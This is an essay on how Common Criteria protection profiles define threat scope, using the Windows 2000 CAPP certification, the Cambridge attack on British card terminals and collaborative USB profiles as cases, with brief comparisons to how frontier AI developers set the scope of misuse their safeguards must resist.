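# Collaborative protection profiles and a shared misuse scope for frontier AI

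## What a protection profile is, and the one Windows 2000 was certified against

A protection profile is a public document that states which security threats every product in a class, such as operating systems or payment terminals, must address and which it may ignore. Profiles are part of the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands developed the standard in the 1990s to merge three older sets of criteria (Sun, Li and colleagues, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, 2022). By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had joined the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's certificates; 17 of them issue certificates and 14 only accept them. A vendor can therefore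 pay for one evaluation and use the certificate to sell in many countries.

The text of a profile matters because officials in one country accept certificates from another without repeating the tests, and a certificate covers only the threats listed in the profile. The profile's threat scope is defined by what that list includes and leaves out. An exclusion is a threat, attacker or use outside that scope, whether the profile excludes it explicitly or assumes it won't arise. Since 2012 the countries in the arrangement have asked vendors, laboratories and certification bodies to negotiate profiles together. A single government agency issued the older profile used to certify Windows 2000.

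### From threats to tests

A profile opens with a definition of the security problem. Under the general model in Common Criteria (2022), this definition can include threats, organisational policies and assumptions. A threat consists of an agent, a harmful action and something of value that the action damages, for example a skilled, paid hacker who copies confidential files from a company network over the internet. Organisational policies are rules that an organisation or a legislator imposes, such as a national standard for passwords. Assumptions are conditions the writers take as given about the product's surroundings.

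The writers derive objectives, short statements in ordinary language of what would solve the problem. They separate the objectives the product itself must achieve from those its surroundings must achieve. For example, if the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B, the matching objective is that the product keeps everything it sends between A and B confidential.

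The writers then translate each product objective into functional requirements, which they pick from the standard's catalogue so that different evaluators will read them the same way. The catalogue has eleven classes, including cryptographic support, security audit, and identification and authentication. The writers also add assurance requirements, which set what the laboratory must examine and how thoroughly. The laboratory reviews design documents and the vendor's test results, searches for vulnerabilities, and runs its own tests to check whether the product does what the functional requirements demand.

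Every objective in this chain must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and each of those must have at least one objective that addresses it. The same rule ties functional requirements to product objectives. Evaluators can therefore catch a threat that no objective addresses, or a security feature with no stated purpose. If all the links are in place, the conclusion is that the product and its surroundings together counter the threats, provided the product meets its requirements and the surroundings meet their objectives.

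The laboratory checks only the first half of that condition. The standard also treats the definition of the security problem as "axiomatic", meaning that the evaluation does not cover how the writers arrived at their threats and assumptions. An evaluator can say that a document deals fully with the five threats it names, but judging whether it should have named a sixth is largely outside the evaluator's job. The standard does note that evaluating the document helps to expose assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product.

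A user community, a regulator or a group of developers typically writes the profile. The vendor writes the security target, which states what one particular product claims and may follow a profile or stand alone. A laboratory can evaluate a profile by itself, for completeness and consistency. To evaluate a product, it first evaluates the vendor's target and then the product against that target. Laboratories work under a national scheme, a government-run or government-recognised body that certifies products in one country. In the United States at the time of Windows 2000, this was a joint programme of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vendors chose, contracted and paid a commercial laboratory, and the programme assigned validators to oversee its work.

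### How an assumption removes a threat

During an evaluation, the laboratory treats every assumption as true and does not test it. To prevent vendors from assuming away what the evaluation is meant to test, the standard allows assumptions only about the product's surroundings. A vendor may assume that the server room has a lock, but not that its own password check works.

Even so, an assumption can exclude a threat just as much as an explicit statement can, and the exclusion is harder to notice. In one of the standard's own examples, if a document makes it an objective for the product's surroundings that no administrator behaves maliciously, the buyer has to ensure this, perhaps by writing penalties into employment contracts. The laboratory has nothing to examine on this point. A malicious administrator can still wreck the system, but the threat is now the buyer's responsibility and may never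 appear in any list of threats.

Suppose a vendor writes its own security target without a protection profile, and its file server lets anyone on the same network read the traffic. The vendor can leave eavesdropping off its list of threats, and the target will then be consistent without any objective, requirement or test for it. Or it can list the threat and assume that the network is private and trustworthy, so that on paper the environment counters the threat. The laboratory can properly pass the product in either case, because its job is to check the product against the target.

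Common Criteria openly describes a version of this possibility that arises after certification. When someone finds a new flaw in a certified product, the developer can fix the product or change the security target so that the flaw falls outside the scope of the evaluation. Either way, the old results may no longer be valid. The protection Common Criteria offers buyers is a warning to check that the security problem in the target matches their own, that their premises can meet the target's objectives for the operating environment, and that they follow the vendor's guidance on installation and use. If any of these conditions fails, they cannot rely on the certificate.

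According to the standard, evaluation exists because many owners of valuable data lack the knowledge to judge security measures for themselves. A profile helps these buyers because a vendor claiming conformance must start from a security problem that somebody else defined, and because two products under the same profile are judged against the same requirements.

### Exact conformance, and what an assurance level measures

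A profile's writers require one of three types of conformance, which determines how tightly the profile binds a vendor. Under demonstrable conformance, the vendor may solve the problem in its own way if it argues that its target is equivalent to the profile or more restrictive. Under strict conformance, which is tighter, the target must contain all the profile's threats and requirements and may add more. The vendor may add an assumption only if the assumption does not cover a threat that the profile requires the product to counter, which rules out the manoeuvre with the private network.

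Exact conformance is the strictest type. The target must reproduce the profile's security problem and objectives identically, with the same requirements and the blanks filled in, and the vendor has discretion only where the profile expressly offers it, as with requirements marked optional. Vendors may not add even a seemingly harmless security feature, because the profile's writers do not want them to claim conformance on the basis of threats or requirements that the writers never considered. Exact conformance was already in use before the 2022 edition brought it into the main body of the standard.

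The standard does not allow a product to conform partially to a profile, so it makes the profile's writers responsible for keeping it from becoming too onerous for vendors to claim. This is sensible, but it also encourages writers to leave out threats that are hard to counter, and the more vendors they hope to attract, the stronger that pressure becomes.

Conformance determines which threats an evaluation covers, while the evaluation assurance level (EAL) determines how closely the laboratory examines the product. Each of the seven levels is a predefined package of assurance requirements. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023* (2023), the European edition of the part of the standard that defines them, describes the lowest, EAL1, as "functionally tested" and the highest, EAL7, as "formally verified design and tested", where formal verification means mathematical proof. In between, EAL3 means that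 the developer has methodically tested and checked the product, and EAL4 that the developer has methodically designed, tested and reviewed it. ISO (2026) published a new edition of that part of the standard in April 2026.

Sun and colleagues warn that a product evaluated at a higher level is not necessarily more secure than one at a lower level, because the two may have different security features. The levels are comparable only when the features are the same. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) concludes that the protection profile is what really matters. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. Shapiro could write software that paints the screen red very reliably and have it evaluated at EAL4, but the customer would be no better off.

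Depth and breadth are linked in only one direction. As an example of an inconsistent document, the standard describes one that names very capable attackers but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis. A demanding list of threats should therefore lead to deeper checking. But a vendor can raise its level as high as its budget allows without adding any threats to the list, which is more or less what happened with Windows 2000.

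### The Controlled Access Protection Profile

On 8 October 1999 the US National Security Agency issued version 1.d of the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP), a profile for general-purpose operating systems. Until then, the familiar benchmark for commercial operating systems had been C2, a class in the evaluation criteria that the Department of Defense published in December 1985. CAPP restated the C2 requirements in the vocabulary of the Common Criteria and replaced the C2 class.

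CAPP lists no threats, which are usually the first link in the chain. The agency instead derived everything from three policies drawn from a defence manual: only authorised users may access the system, users may see and change only what they need to know, and users are accountable for their actions. From there the chain runs as usual. The accountability policy, for instance, becomes an objective that the system record users' security-relevant actions, and then a set of audit requirements covering which events to log, who may read the log, and how to keep it from filling up and losing entries.

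The agency openly states the profile's limits in the overview. It describes a level of protection suited to an assumed "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which needs protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It adds that the profile is not meant for circumstances that call for protection against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers, and that it does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. The section on assumptions contains seven more conditions, most of which also exclude something.

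| Assumption | What the profile takes as given | What falls outside the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A.LOCATE | The computers stand in facilities with controlled access | An intruder who reaches the machine |
| A.PROTECT | Nobody without authority physically modifies the critical hardware and software | Tampering with the equipment |
| A.MANAGE | Competent people manage the system | Mistakes by unqualified staff |
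| A.NO_EVIL_ADM | Administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and follow the instructions | A rogue or negligent administrator |
| A.COOP | Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment | An insider who sets out to do harm |
| A.PEER | Every other system the product communicates with has the same management and the same security rules | Attacks from any outside network, including the internet |
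| A.CONNECT | Connections to peripheral devices stay inside the controlled facilities, and internal lines have adequate protection | Tapping of internal lines |

A.PEER is the most consequential line in the profile for a computer of the year 2000. The agency states that CAPP has no requirements that deal with trust in external systems or in the communication links to them. That suited many installations in 1985, but very few by the time a vendor was ready to certify against the new profile.

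### The certificate of October 2002

Microsoft submitted Windows 2000 and paid for the evaluation, which Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) carried out. SAIC, a commercial laboratory, had already evaluated Windows NT 4.0 under the old C2 class. The Aerospace Corporation supplied the validators. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report*, dated 25 October 2002, reports that the product conformed to CAPP and met EAL4 with one addition, a systematic procedure for tracking and correcting flaws. The certificate covered the Professional, Server and Advanced Server versions with Service Pack 3 and one specific patch.

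SAIC's evaluators installed five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages accounts for a network). They ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on every configuration and each manual test on one of them. They also wrote their own tests, partly for areas where they thought Microsoft's tests were missing or inadequate, and concluded that the two sets together covered all of the product's security functions.

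The validators' summary of the assumptions closely follows the profile on networks, administrators and physical access, but differs on ordinary users. The profile assumes that users cooperate in a benign environment, whereas the validators call the environment "relatively benign" and say that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the security controls. These statements are hard to reconcile, but most likely both refer to an employee who tries to open files he should not see, which is the kind of "casual" attempt that CAPP covers. Neither mentions an outsider on the internet.

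### Shapiro's criticism

Within days of the announcement, Jonathan Shapiro posted an essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, that criticized both the profile and the level. On the profile, he quoted the agency's overview and paraphrased it as advice not to connect the machine to the internet, run e-mail, or install software unless you trust its developer completely, and to hope that nobody who works for you is out to get you. Many customers bought Windows 2000 to do several of the things this advice ruled out, so the certificate did not cover their situation.

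The paraphrase is sharp, but the text supports it. Shapiro relied on the overview alone, and A.PEER supports the advice about the internet more directly than the passage he quoted. His larger conclusion, that a government certification had confirmed that Windows security was hopelessly inadequate, goes too far. An evaluation that doesn't examine how well a system resists determined attackers gives no evidence either way about that resistance. Many people in the field thought Windows 2000 would do badly against such attackers, and they may have been right, but the certificate did not show it.

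Shapiro argued that EAL4 amounts to a review of paperwork, like an audit in which the accountant confirms that all the documents are there but never checks a figure. An evaluation at that level, he wrote, need not examine the software at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with the National Information Assurance Partnership's report of SAIC's testing. His narrower complaint, that the evaluators inspect almost none of the code, is consistent with the report, which describes tests of the system's interfaces but no line-by-line reading.

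Shapiro (2002) was more measured in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list on 2 November 2002. He called the gap between the two middle levels, EAL3 and EAL4, significant. At EAL3 a vendor basically has to show that it has a systematic process for quality assurance and uses it. At EAL4 the evaluators read the design documents and check whether they meet the profile's requirements, so the vendor needs to have a design. He also advised readers to treat the "moderate" level of risk for which the agency had written CAPP as "low". He explained that the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet, and that people in the Common Criteria community tended to inflate their grades because they feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

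In a second message in the same thread, Shapiro said he did not see how a profile that names EAL3 as its assurance level could properly lead to a certificate at EAL4, but added at once that he might have misunderstood. He probably had, because CAPP does not call EAL3 a maximum, and strict conformance, as the 2022 edition defines it, lets a vendor exceed a profile's assurance requirements. Exact conformance would forbid this. Microsoft also had features evaluated that CAPP does not mention, such as file encryption and virtual private networks. Exact conformance would have allowed this only if the profile's writers had provided for those features.

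Shapiro argued that examining a product more closely against weak requirements only makes one surer that the requirements are weak. That is a little unfair, because buyers who did run closed, well-managed networks learned more from an EAL4 evaluation than they would have from EAL3. For everyone else he had a point, because the extra money paid for a deeper examination when the problem was that the requirements covered too little.

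### The defence

Microsoft and the trade press answered the critics, and some of their answers hold up well. The first is that a certificate never guaranteed what the critics found missing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared it to a Good Housekeeping seal: it shows purchasers that a product has the security features its maker advertises and that they can configure it to fit a named profile. Each buyer must decide whether those features meet their needs. The validation report opens with a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement by any US government agency.

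The second answer is disclosure. The agency stated CAPP's limits in plain English in the overview of a public document, so Shapiro could make his case by quoting three sentences. If each vendor had written its own target with a private list of assumptions, he would have had much less to work with and would have had to start again for each vendor.

Another argument is that nothing better was available. Shapiro conceded that CAPP was the most complete operating-system profile standardised at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect, though they were more resistant to penetration. Microsoft's *Overview* says that, according to the standard's drafters, levels above EAL4 are for products built with specialised security engineering, which leaves EAL4 as the highest level for ordinary commercial software. It also acknowledges that certified products are not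 free of all vulnerabilities.

The defence is weak because disclosure of this sort protects only buyers who read profiles. The same Microsoft paper tells customers that the certification covers "the broadest set of real world scenarios", and it names CAPP several times but never mentions non-hostile users or the ban on outside networks. It also reports that the US Department of Defense planned to use only systems evaluated under the Common Criteria. Under a rule like that, a busy purchasing officer who has found a certificate has little reason to go on to the seven assumptions. Buyers who did not read the profile would mainly have seen the EAL4 rating, which gives no information about threats.

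### Where the exclusion sat

The shared profile, CAPP, excluded hostile attackers, so the vendor did not need to arrange the exclusion. A government security agency had signed the profile, and the exclusion applied equally to any operating system certified against it. The profile was still in use in December 2005, when TaoSecurity reported evaluations of Microsoft products against it.

No one seems to have planned this either. The agency was replacing the C2 class and aimed at equivalent protection, so it kept assumptions from 1985. It circulated a draft to outside reviewers, and the revision history lists the resulting changes: a reformatted list of audit events, the replacement of one audit requirement with another, a moved section, and a clarified objective. None of the listed changes affected the assumptions about users or networks.

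A shared profile still helped buyers. Microsoft could not drop the audit requirements or the access controls, as it could have in a target of its own, and every competitor that claimed CAPP had to meet the same minimum. When the scope turned out to be too narrow, the fault was in one public document, where a single critic could point it out. But the minimum was only as good as the list its writers started from. Having someone other than the vendor write the profile removed one reason for convenient exclusions, but a public body can make them as easily as a company if it inherits old wording or wants a profile that existing products can meet.

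The same question arises for artificial intelligence because developers of the most capable models have to decide which kinds of misuse, and by whom, their safeguards must withstand. Each developer sets this misuse scope largely for itself in a safety framework, a published policy on the severe risks it tracks and what it does about them. In Common Criteria terms, this is close to a vendor writing a security target without a protection profile to meet. The developer can leave out an inconvenient kind of misuse, or assume that some outside control will catch the culprit, and anyone who tests the model against the framework won't find the gap. A shared scope would make it harder for a single company to do this. CAPP is also a reason to ask who would write the shared scope, which attackers they would have in mind, and how soon anyone would review its assumptions.

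## Card payment terminals: industry rules that missed a cheap attack

The profile used for Windows 2000 left hostile attackers out of its threat scope, but the security rules for British card terminals included the attack that later defeated two approved models. The terminals' failure therefore can't have been caused by an omission from the list of threats.

A card terminal, or PIN entry device, is the keypad and card reader on a shop counter. By 2008 British banks had moved to chip cards under EMV, a set of standards named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa. The customer types a PIN and the chip checks it. The cards kept a magnetic strip for cash machines that could not read the chip and for countries that had not adopted EMV. The chip held a copy of the strip's data and sent it to the terminal at every purchase. Anyone who captured that data and the PIN could make a strip-only copy of the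 card and withdraw cash with it.

### Two sets of rules

APACS, the trade association of the British banks, issued a protection profile for terminals in July 2003. Eurosmart's *Protection Profile Survey for smart cards and similar devices* (2008) lists it as certified at EAL4 with a more demanding vulnerability analysis. CESG, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that ran the British national scheme, certified it. The profile required a terminal to resist the addition of any device that taps the PIN, either by detecting the device with high probability or by responding automatically in a way that preserved security.

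Visa set out its own rules in a March 2004 manual. A terminal could pass by meeting any one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, it would detect a PIN-stealing bug, inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours, or inserting one would cost more than $25,000. Visa thus defined part of its threat scope by cost, leaving out attackers who could spend more than $25,000 on each terminal.

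Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory. In written answers to the Cambridge researchers who later examined the terminals, APACS said that the developer contracted with the laboratory and chose it from those approved. Shopkeepers bought terminals from a list approved by the banks, and customers had no say in the choice. All but the largest shops usually got their terminals from their own bank, which often offered only one make.

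### What the Cambridge researchers found

In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the most widely deployed terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, by then a VeriFone model. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack. Visa had approved both models, and the Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against the APACS profile.

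Both terminals had defences against tampering, and most of these worked as intended. The Ingenico, for example, had a switch that reacted when someone opened the case and a layer of sensors to detect drilling. The defences protected the cryptographic keys fairly well, but in both models an attacker could reach the line that carried the card details and PIN unencrypted between the card and the terminal. The researchers tapped this line on working terminals of both models.

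Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson wrote that an attack which "should have required $25,000" needed a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire and some creative thinking. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. They reported in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that recording and analysing the data took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, they repeated the attack in a London shop with the owner's consent, and captured a consenting journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

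The comparison with Visa's thresholds is slightly unfair, because the minutes cover only attaching a tap, after someone has worked out where to put it. The researchers did not report how long they spent finding the weak point. If Visa's ten hours included that preparation, the terminals might have met one of the four conditions, though Visa's rule, as the researchers report it, covers only inserting the bug. The cost gap is too large for preparation to matter much. Only the first attacker has to do the research, and anyone who copies the method pays the lower price for each terminal.

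### A gap between the parts

The attack worked because several organisations had each made a decision that depended on someone else's. The terminal designers left the data line within reach. The banks issued cheaper cards that could not decrypt a PIN, so the terminal had to send it unencrypted. They also still accepted magnetic-strip copies. Visa had recommended in 2002 that the chip carry a different check value from the strip, which would have made the captured data less useful for cloning, but the researchers found banks still issuing cards without it in February 2008.

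An industry insider who had worked on a closely related product told the researchers that the requirements for each module met or exceeded best practice. But the designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the security of the whole system. No document stated what the card and the terminal could each rely on the other to protect. The core EMV specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 pages from Visa. Many decisions that affected security appeared only in individual banks' confidential documents. Drimer and colleagues wrote that in these conditions each designer may hope that "someone else's work" will make up for the limits of his own.

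The specifications the researchers examined also seemed to consider only passive taps, which listen without changing anything. Eight of the fifteen cards they examined had no signature protecting the data that specifies how the terminal should verify the PIN. An attacker who could alter messages between card and terminal could therefore change that data and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted, even if the bank had paid for cards that supported encryption.

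Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe the same problem in the IBM 4758, a hardened module that banks used to store cryptographic keys. Its hardware and core software were certified at the highest level of an American standard for cryptographic equipment. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled who could extract keys, and an attacker could use a flaw in that software to extract them without breaching the physical defences.

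A profile for one class of product can leave this kind of threat uncovered even if all its exclusions are reasonable, because nobody may be responsible for making its assumptions true. Similarly, an AI model developer might rely on the companies building applications to screen their users, while those companies rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests, and both might satisfy their own policies.

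### The replies

The researchers sent their draft to the organisations concerned in November 2007, and most of the replies came in February 2008, shortly before the BBC broadcast.

"The evaluation process did not fail," APACS wrote, because the devices had passed at the level of protection in the criteria and against the stated attack potential, a rating of the skill, time and equipment an attack needs. It refused to name the laboratories, release the reports or withdraw the terminals, though it said both models were at the end of their life and no longer available for new deployments. It considered the attack harder than the researchers claimed, difficult to carry out on many terminals, and uneconomic for criminals who had simpler methods. It also asked for clarification because the paper seemed to describe a method that did not require an attacker to defeat the tamper protection, which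 was the researchers' main finding.

Dunn (2008), Visa's senior vice president for fraud management, replied that the paper contained nothing about the security of the terminals that Visa did not already know, and that it remained unclear how much effort the attacks required. The letter is dated 26 February 2008, the day of the broadcast, so the researchers' later statement that Visa had remained silent is wrong. The letter is strange, though, because Visa claims to have known about the weakness but does not explain why it had approved the terminals.

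VeriFone (2008) said that the Dione had passed the Visa rules then in force, that those rules had since been revised twice, and that the laboratory's name was confidential. It referred several other questions to APACS and the card industry's standards body. Ingenico did not answer the researchers, but it said in a statement in IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* that the method needed specialist knowledge, could not work on a large scale and did not take account of the industry's fraud monitoring.

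The most revealing reply that Drimer and colleagues report came from GCHQ. The arrangement by which countries recognise each other's certificates requires evaluation reports for certified products to be public, but the Ingenico terminal had never gone through certification. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it and APACS had approved it on the basis of the laboratory's secret report, with no national scheme overseeing the work. GCHQ had certified the profile but, in its view, had nothing to do with the terminal. It objected only to false claims that a product was "certified" and did not mind anyone calling a product "Common Criteria evaluated", though few shopkeepers can have known the difference.

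Later frauds weaken the industry's claim that tampering did not pay. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, report that in 2008 criminals posing as service engineers planted bugs in terminals in Irish supermarkets, and that police exposed a large operation that had put transmitters into terminals during or soon after manufacture. A court also convicted a man of £2 million of fraud based on terminal tampering. APACS had acknowledged some tampering, but said it was rare and of a different type from the Cambridge attack. These cases show that criminals could make money from tampered terminals, though not that they used the Cambridge method. In August 2008 The Register (2008) quoted an APACS spokeswoman as saying that such devices could be made tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof, and that APACS welcomed the Cambridge research.

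### A short public document

Drimer and colleagues proposed that any complex system on which the public must rely should have a security architecture document. It would state the threats the whole system must cope with and the mechanisms that address them, and trace both to the main interfaces between parts. For each protected boundary, it would state:

- what its designers assume about attackers and about the protection that any outer layer provides;
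- which data crosses it, and what guarantees that data needs;
- what guarantees it gives to whatever is inside, including any further protected parts.

The document should be only a few pages long, because engineers who also have to worry about cost and reliability won't follow complicated rules. It should also list every combination of protocol options that affects the protected data, partly to discourage designers from adding more options.

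The researchers applied the method to the British system, using four boundaries (the merchant, the terminal, the card and the customer) and three things to protect (the card details, the PIN and the price on the screen). The card protects the PIN it stores, but the PIN also has to travel from the terminal to the card, and the options the British banks had chosen did not guarantee its secrecy on the way. Either the banks had to encrypt it, the terminal had to protect the line physically, or somebody had to compensate customers for the resulting fraud.

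This would probably have exposed the gap, and leaving it open once it was public would have been embarrassing. The proposal is weaker on who would write the document. Card networks, manufacturers and banks each held part of the necessary information, and the banks kept much of theirs confidential. An organisation able to make them all disclose their choices would already have much of the power needed to fix the system.

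### Scope, losses or evaluation

The most immediate explanation is poor evaluation. The researchers say that the equipment did not meet the goals in either set of rules. This class of attack was already known, since a survey that acknowledged help from Ingenico's own engineers had described it, apparently on the basis of work done mostly in 2005. A single careless laboratory could be to blame, and outsiders cannot rule that out because nobody would name the laboratories. But this does not explain why the approvals survived the discovery. APACS said that the process worked, so the industry was now defending the approvals, even if they began as a laboratory's mistake.

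The scope was also at fault, though less obviously than in CAPP. The researchers argue that the APACS profile should never have assumed that a terminal could protect its link with the card. They had devised, but not yet built, a second attack that would bypass the tamper protection by hiding a listening device in the card slot. If it worked, perhaps no cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirement, and the laboratories had an impossible task. The banks had a financial reason to believe otherwise. Drimer and colleagues estimate that issuing the cheaper cards saved the banks perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts, or about $70 million. The banks' own profile made those cards look acceptable by requiring the terminal to protect the PIN. This unrealistic requirement had the same effect as an exclusion usually does, while looking stricter.

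An independent author might have noticed this gap, but manufacturers have done worse when writing their own protection profiles. In 1999, a group of cash machine manufacturers wrote a profile that, according to the researchers, missed many well-known problems and relied on developers to document their own vulnerabilities.

Who bore the losses explains more than either of these. European customers generally lacked the protection that American law gave bank customers, and banks routinely accused people who reported fraud of negligence or even complicity. The banks were therefore approving terminals whose failures could cost somebody else money, a problem economists call moral hazard. The terminals fit this explanation well, since they protected bank and merchant secrets much better than customers' PINs. However, the researchers examined only two models, and their account of how banks treated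 customers draws partly on disputes they had been involved in. The Cambridge papers give no figure for how much of the fraud the banks refunded, so the size of the incentive is unclear.

I think the three causes worked in sequence. The banks had an incentive to favor an optimistic scope, a laboratory chosen and paid by the manufacturer had little reason to challenge it, and secrecy prevented anyone else from doing so. A better-written profile would have helped only with the first step.

 

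Murdoch and colleagues trace the problem to a change in who relies on certificates. The 1970 report behind the first American security criteria, edited by the computer scientist Willis Ware, assumed that one authority was responsible for both a system and its inspection, so a poor inspection put the authority's own secrets at risk. In card payments, responsibility is divided among banks, card networks, manufacturers and customers, and banks have asked courts to rely on certification while withholding the reports. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that where people other than a system's owner depend on a certificate, manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory or the type of certification. They also want the reports made public and a new evaluation whenever criminals become more capable.

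In their 2009 article, Drimer and colleagues make the most concrete proposal for changing the incentives. Each certificate for equipment the public has to use would carry a mandatory reward of $10,000 for each vulnerability found at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay the reward, so every careless evaluation would cost them money.

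## USB storage devices: how vendors and governments negotiate a profile

Drimer and colleagues wanted careless evaluations to cost somebody money. The governments that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates instead changed who writes the profiles. At a meeting in Paris on 17 September 2012, their management committee agreed that vendors, laboratories and government agencies should write profiles together. A profile written this way is called a collaborative protection profile (cPP), and the group that writes and maintains it is called a technical community. They tried this first on encrypted USB sticks.

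### Why the countries changed the rules

Under the recognition arrangement of May 2000, every participating country accepted the others' certificates up to EAL4. This required a good deal of trust, because an official in one country cannot see how carefully a laboratory in another has worked. By 2012 that trust was weakening. A speaker at the smart card research conference CARDIS (2012) listed consistency between national schemes, laboratories and evaluations among the standard's problems, and thought it mattered more as more countries issued certificates. The speaker also observed that EAL4 may not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by a critic at atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, said that some nations had apparently concluded that they could not trust the others' certificates up to the levels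 they used to accept.

Governments also bought little based on each other's profiles. The Common Criteria website collected every nation's profiles, and all the nations recognised them, but a vendor could hold a recognised certificate that no procurement office had asked for. In *Purpose Driven Dev of cPPs*, Smithson asked a conference audience whether the nations agreed with those profiles and purchased the certified products.

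The Common Criteria Management Committee responded by calling for more standardisation. The first key point of its *Vision Statement* is that ordinary commercial products need to become more secure without severe effects on their price or time to market. The second is that technical communities should write profiles, with supporting documents for evaluators, so that results become comparable and reproducible. The committee also wanted several nations to use the same profiles for procurement and hoped the profiles would become tools for fair competition.

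The contentious part was that, where no collaborative profile existed or applied, countries would recognise a certificate only up to EAL2. According to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (CCRA stands for Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement), all the nations agreed on the idea of collaborative profiles, but two objected to this limit. atsec (2012) pointed out that collaborative profiles were unlikely to cover every product governments need, and that a government wanting to share the cost of evaluating an uncovered product would have to settle for EAL2, whatever its requirements. The post also quoted Yi Mao's point that a vendor's product may fit no collaborative profile because it is new.

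atsec sells evaluations and so had an interest in keeping higher levels recognised, but its other criticism is harder to dismiss. A year later, atsec (2013) argued that the arrangement had never specified the technical competence that schemes and laboratories needed, or set up proper oversight of them. A better profile does not fix that. The British card terminals failed against rules that already covered the attack, and a jointly written profile would have gone to the same laboratories. What the reform could do was tell evaluators more exactly which tests to run.

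### What a certificate is now worth abroad

The countries took almost two years to turn the statement into a new arrangement. Eight of them edited the text. The consultancy Corsec reported from the 2013 Common Criteria conference, in *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, that they had produced 17 versions before all 26 members agreed in principle. The final text dates from July 2014 and was ratified on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

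Members now recognise the following certificates from one another:

- certificates for products evaluated against a collaborative profile, as long as the evaluation uses the profile strictly as its writers intended, up to EAL4 with procedures for correcting flaws;
- certificates for products evaluated in any other way, up to EAL2 with the same addition;
- certificates for profiles themselves, collaborative or not.

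Above those limits, a certificate counts only in the country that issued it, unless another country chooses to accept it. A group of European countries accept each other's certificates for smart cards and similar products.

Communities have stayed well below the EAL4 limit. The highest level in the official list, Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, is EAL2 with flaw correction, for databases. Most entries have no level because their writers picked individual assurance requirements instead. The requirements picked for the USB profile, such as a basic description of the product's interfaces and a label identifying its version, are those of EAL1.

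Recognition also spreads a profile's exclusions to countries whose governments never took part in the discussion. There were 36 member countries by August 2025, and only a minority had joined the working group on USB devices.

### From a request to a technical community

The countries had no procedure for writing profiles jointly, so their technical committee, the Common Criteria Development Board, developed one using a single type of product, USB storage devices. It formed a working group, with Sweden as liaison, and planned to base the general procedure on the group's prototype. The table shows when the USB effort reached each stage.

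| Stage | Who acts | USB devices |
|---|---|---|
| Request, and check for need | Governments, through the development board | Working group of 11 countries by October 2013, later 12 |
| Essential security requirements | Government working group | Version 2.0, 28 October 2013 |
| Position statements | Each government for itself | Eight, from 30 October 2013 to 26 August 2014 |
| Terms of reference | Technical community | Approved 7 July 2014 |
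| Definition of threats and assumptions | Technical community | Version 0.6, 29 August 2014 |
| Drafts for public comment | Technical community | First in July 2015, last in late 2018 |
| Final profile | Technical community | Dated 13 December 2019, published 10 November 2020 |
| Supporting document for evaluators | Community writes, governments approve | Dated December 2019, still awaiting review in November 2025 |
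| Endorsement statements | Each government for itself | None listed in May 2021 |

The procedure starts with a request for a profile covering a type of product. The governments then check whether one is needed. This check should prevent the duplication of existing profiles, which speakers at the 2013 conference warned against.

If a profile is needed, a few governments describe what they want in a document called the essential security requirements. It is written in ordinary language, without the standard's catalogue codes, and the one for USB devices was three pages long. It covers what the product is for, what it must protect, what access and resources an attacker has, and what the product must do. The public can then comment. Sweden and Germany, for example, wrote the requirements for a database profile and put them out for public review in October 2016, long before a profile existed.

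Each government can then publish a position statement for or against the requirements. Common Criteria's *Technical Communities* links to a public page of these statements for each type of product. Vendors can use them to learn which governments want the product before sending engineers to years of meetings. The United States issued its statement on USB devices two days after the date on the requirements. Japan took ten months, and by then the community had already approved its terms of reference.

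The technical community then forms by open invitation. Anyone interested in the USB group could join by e-mail. Common Criteria's *International Technical Communities and Collaborative Protection Profiles* calls for, at minimum, developers, government experts who know the threats, and evaluators who can judge what a test would cost. Marketing staff may help at the first meeting, but the work depends on the engineers. At least two vendors must take part so that no company can write a profile around its own product.

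Two is a low number, though, because two vendors whose products share a weakness have the same reason to leave it out of the profile, and the rule does not address this.

### What the governments left out at the start

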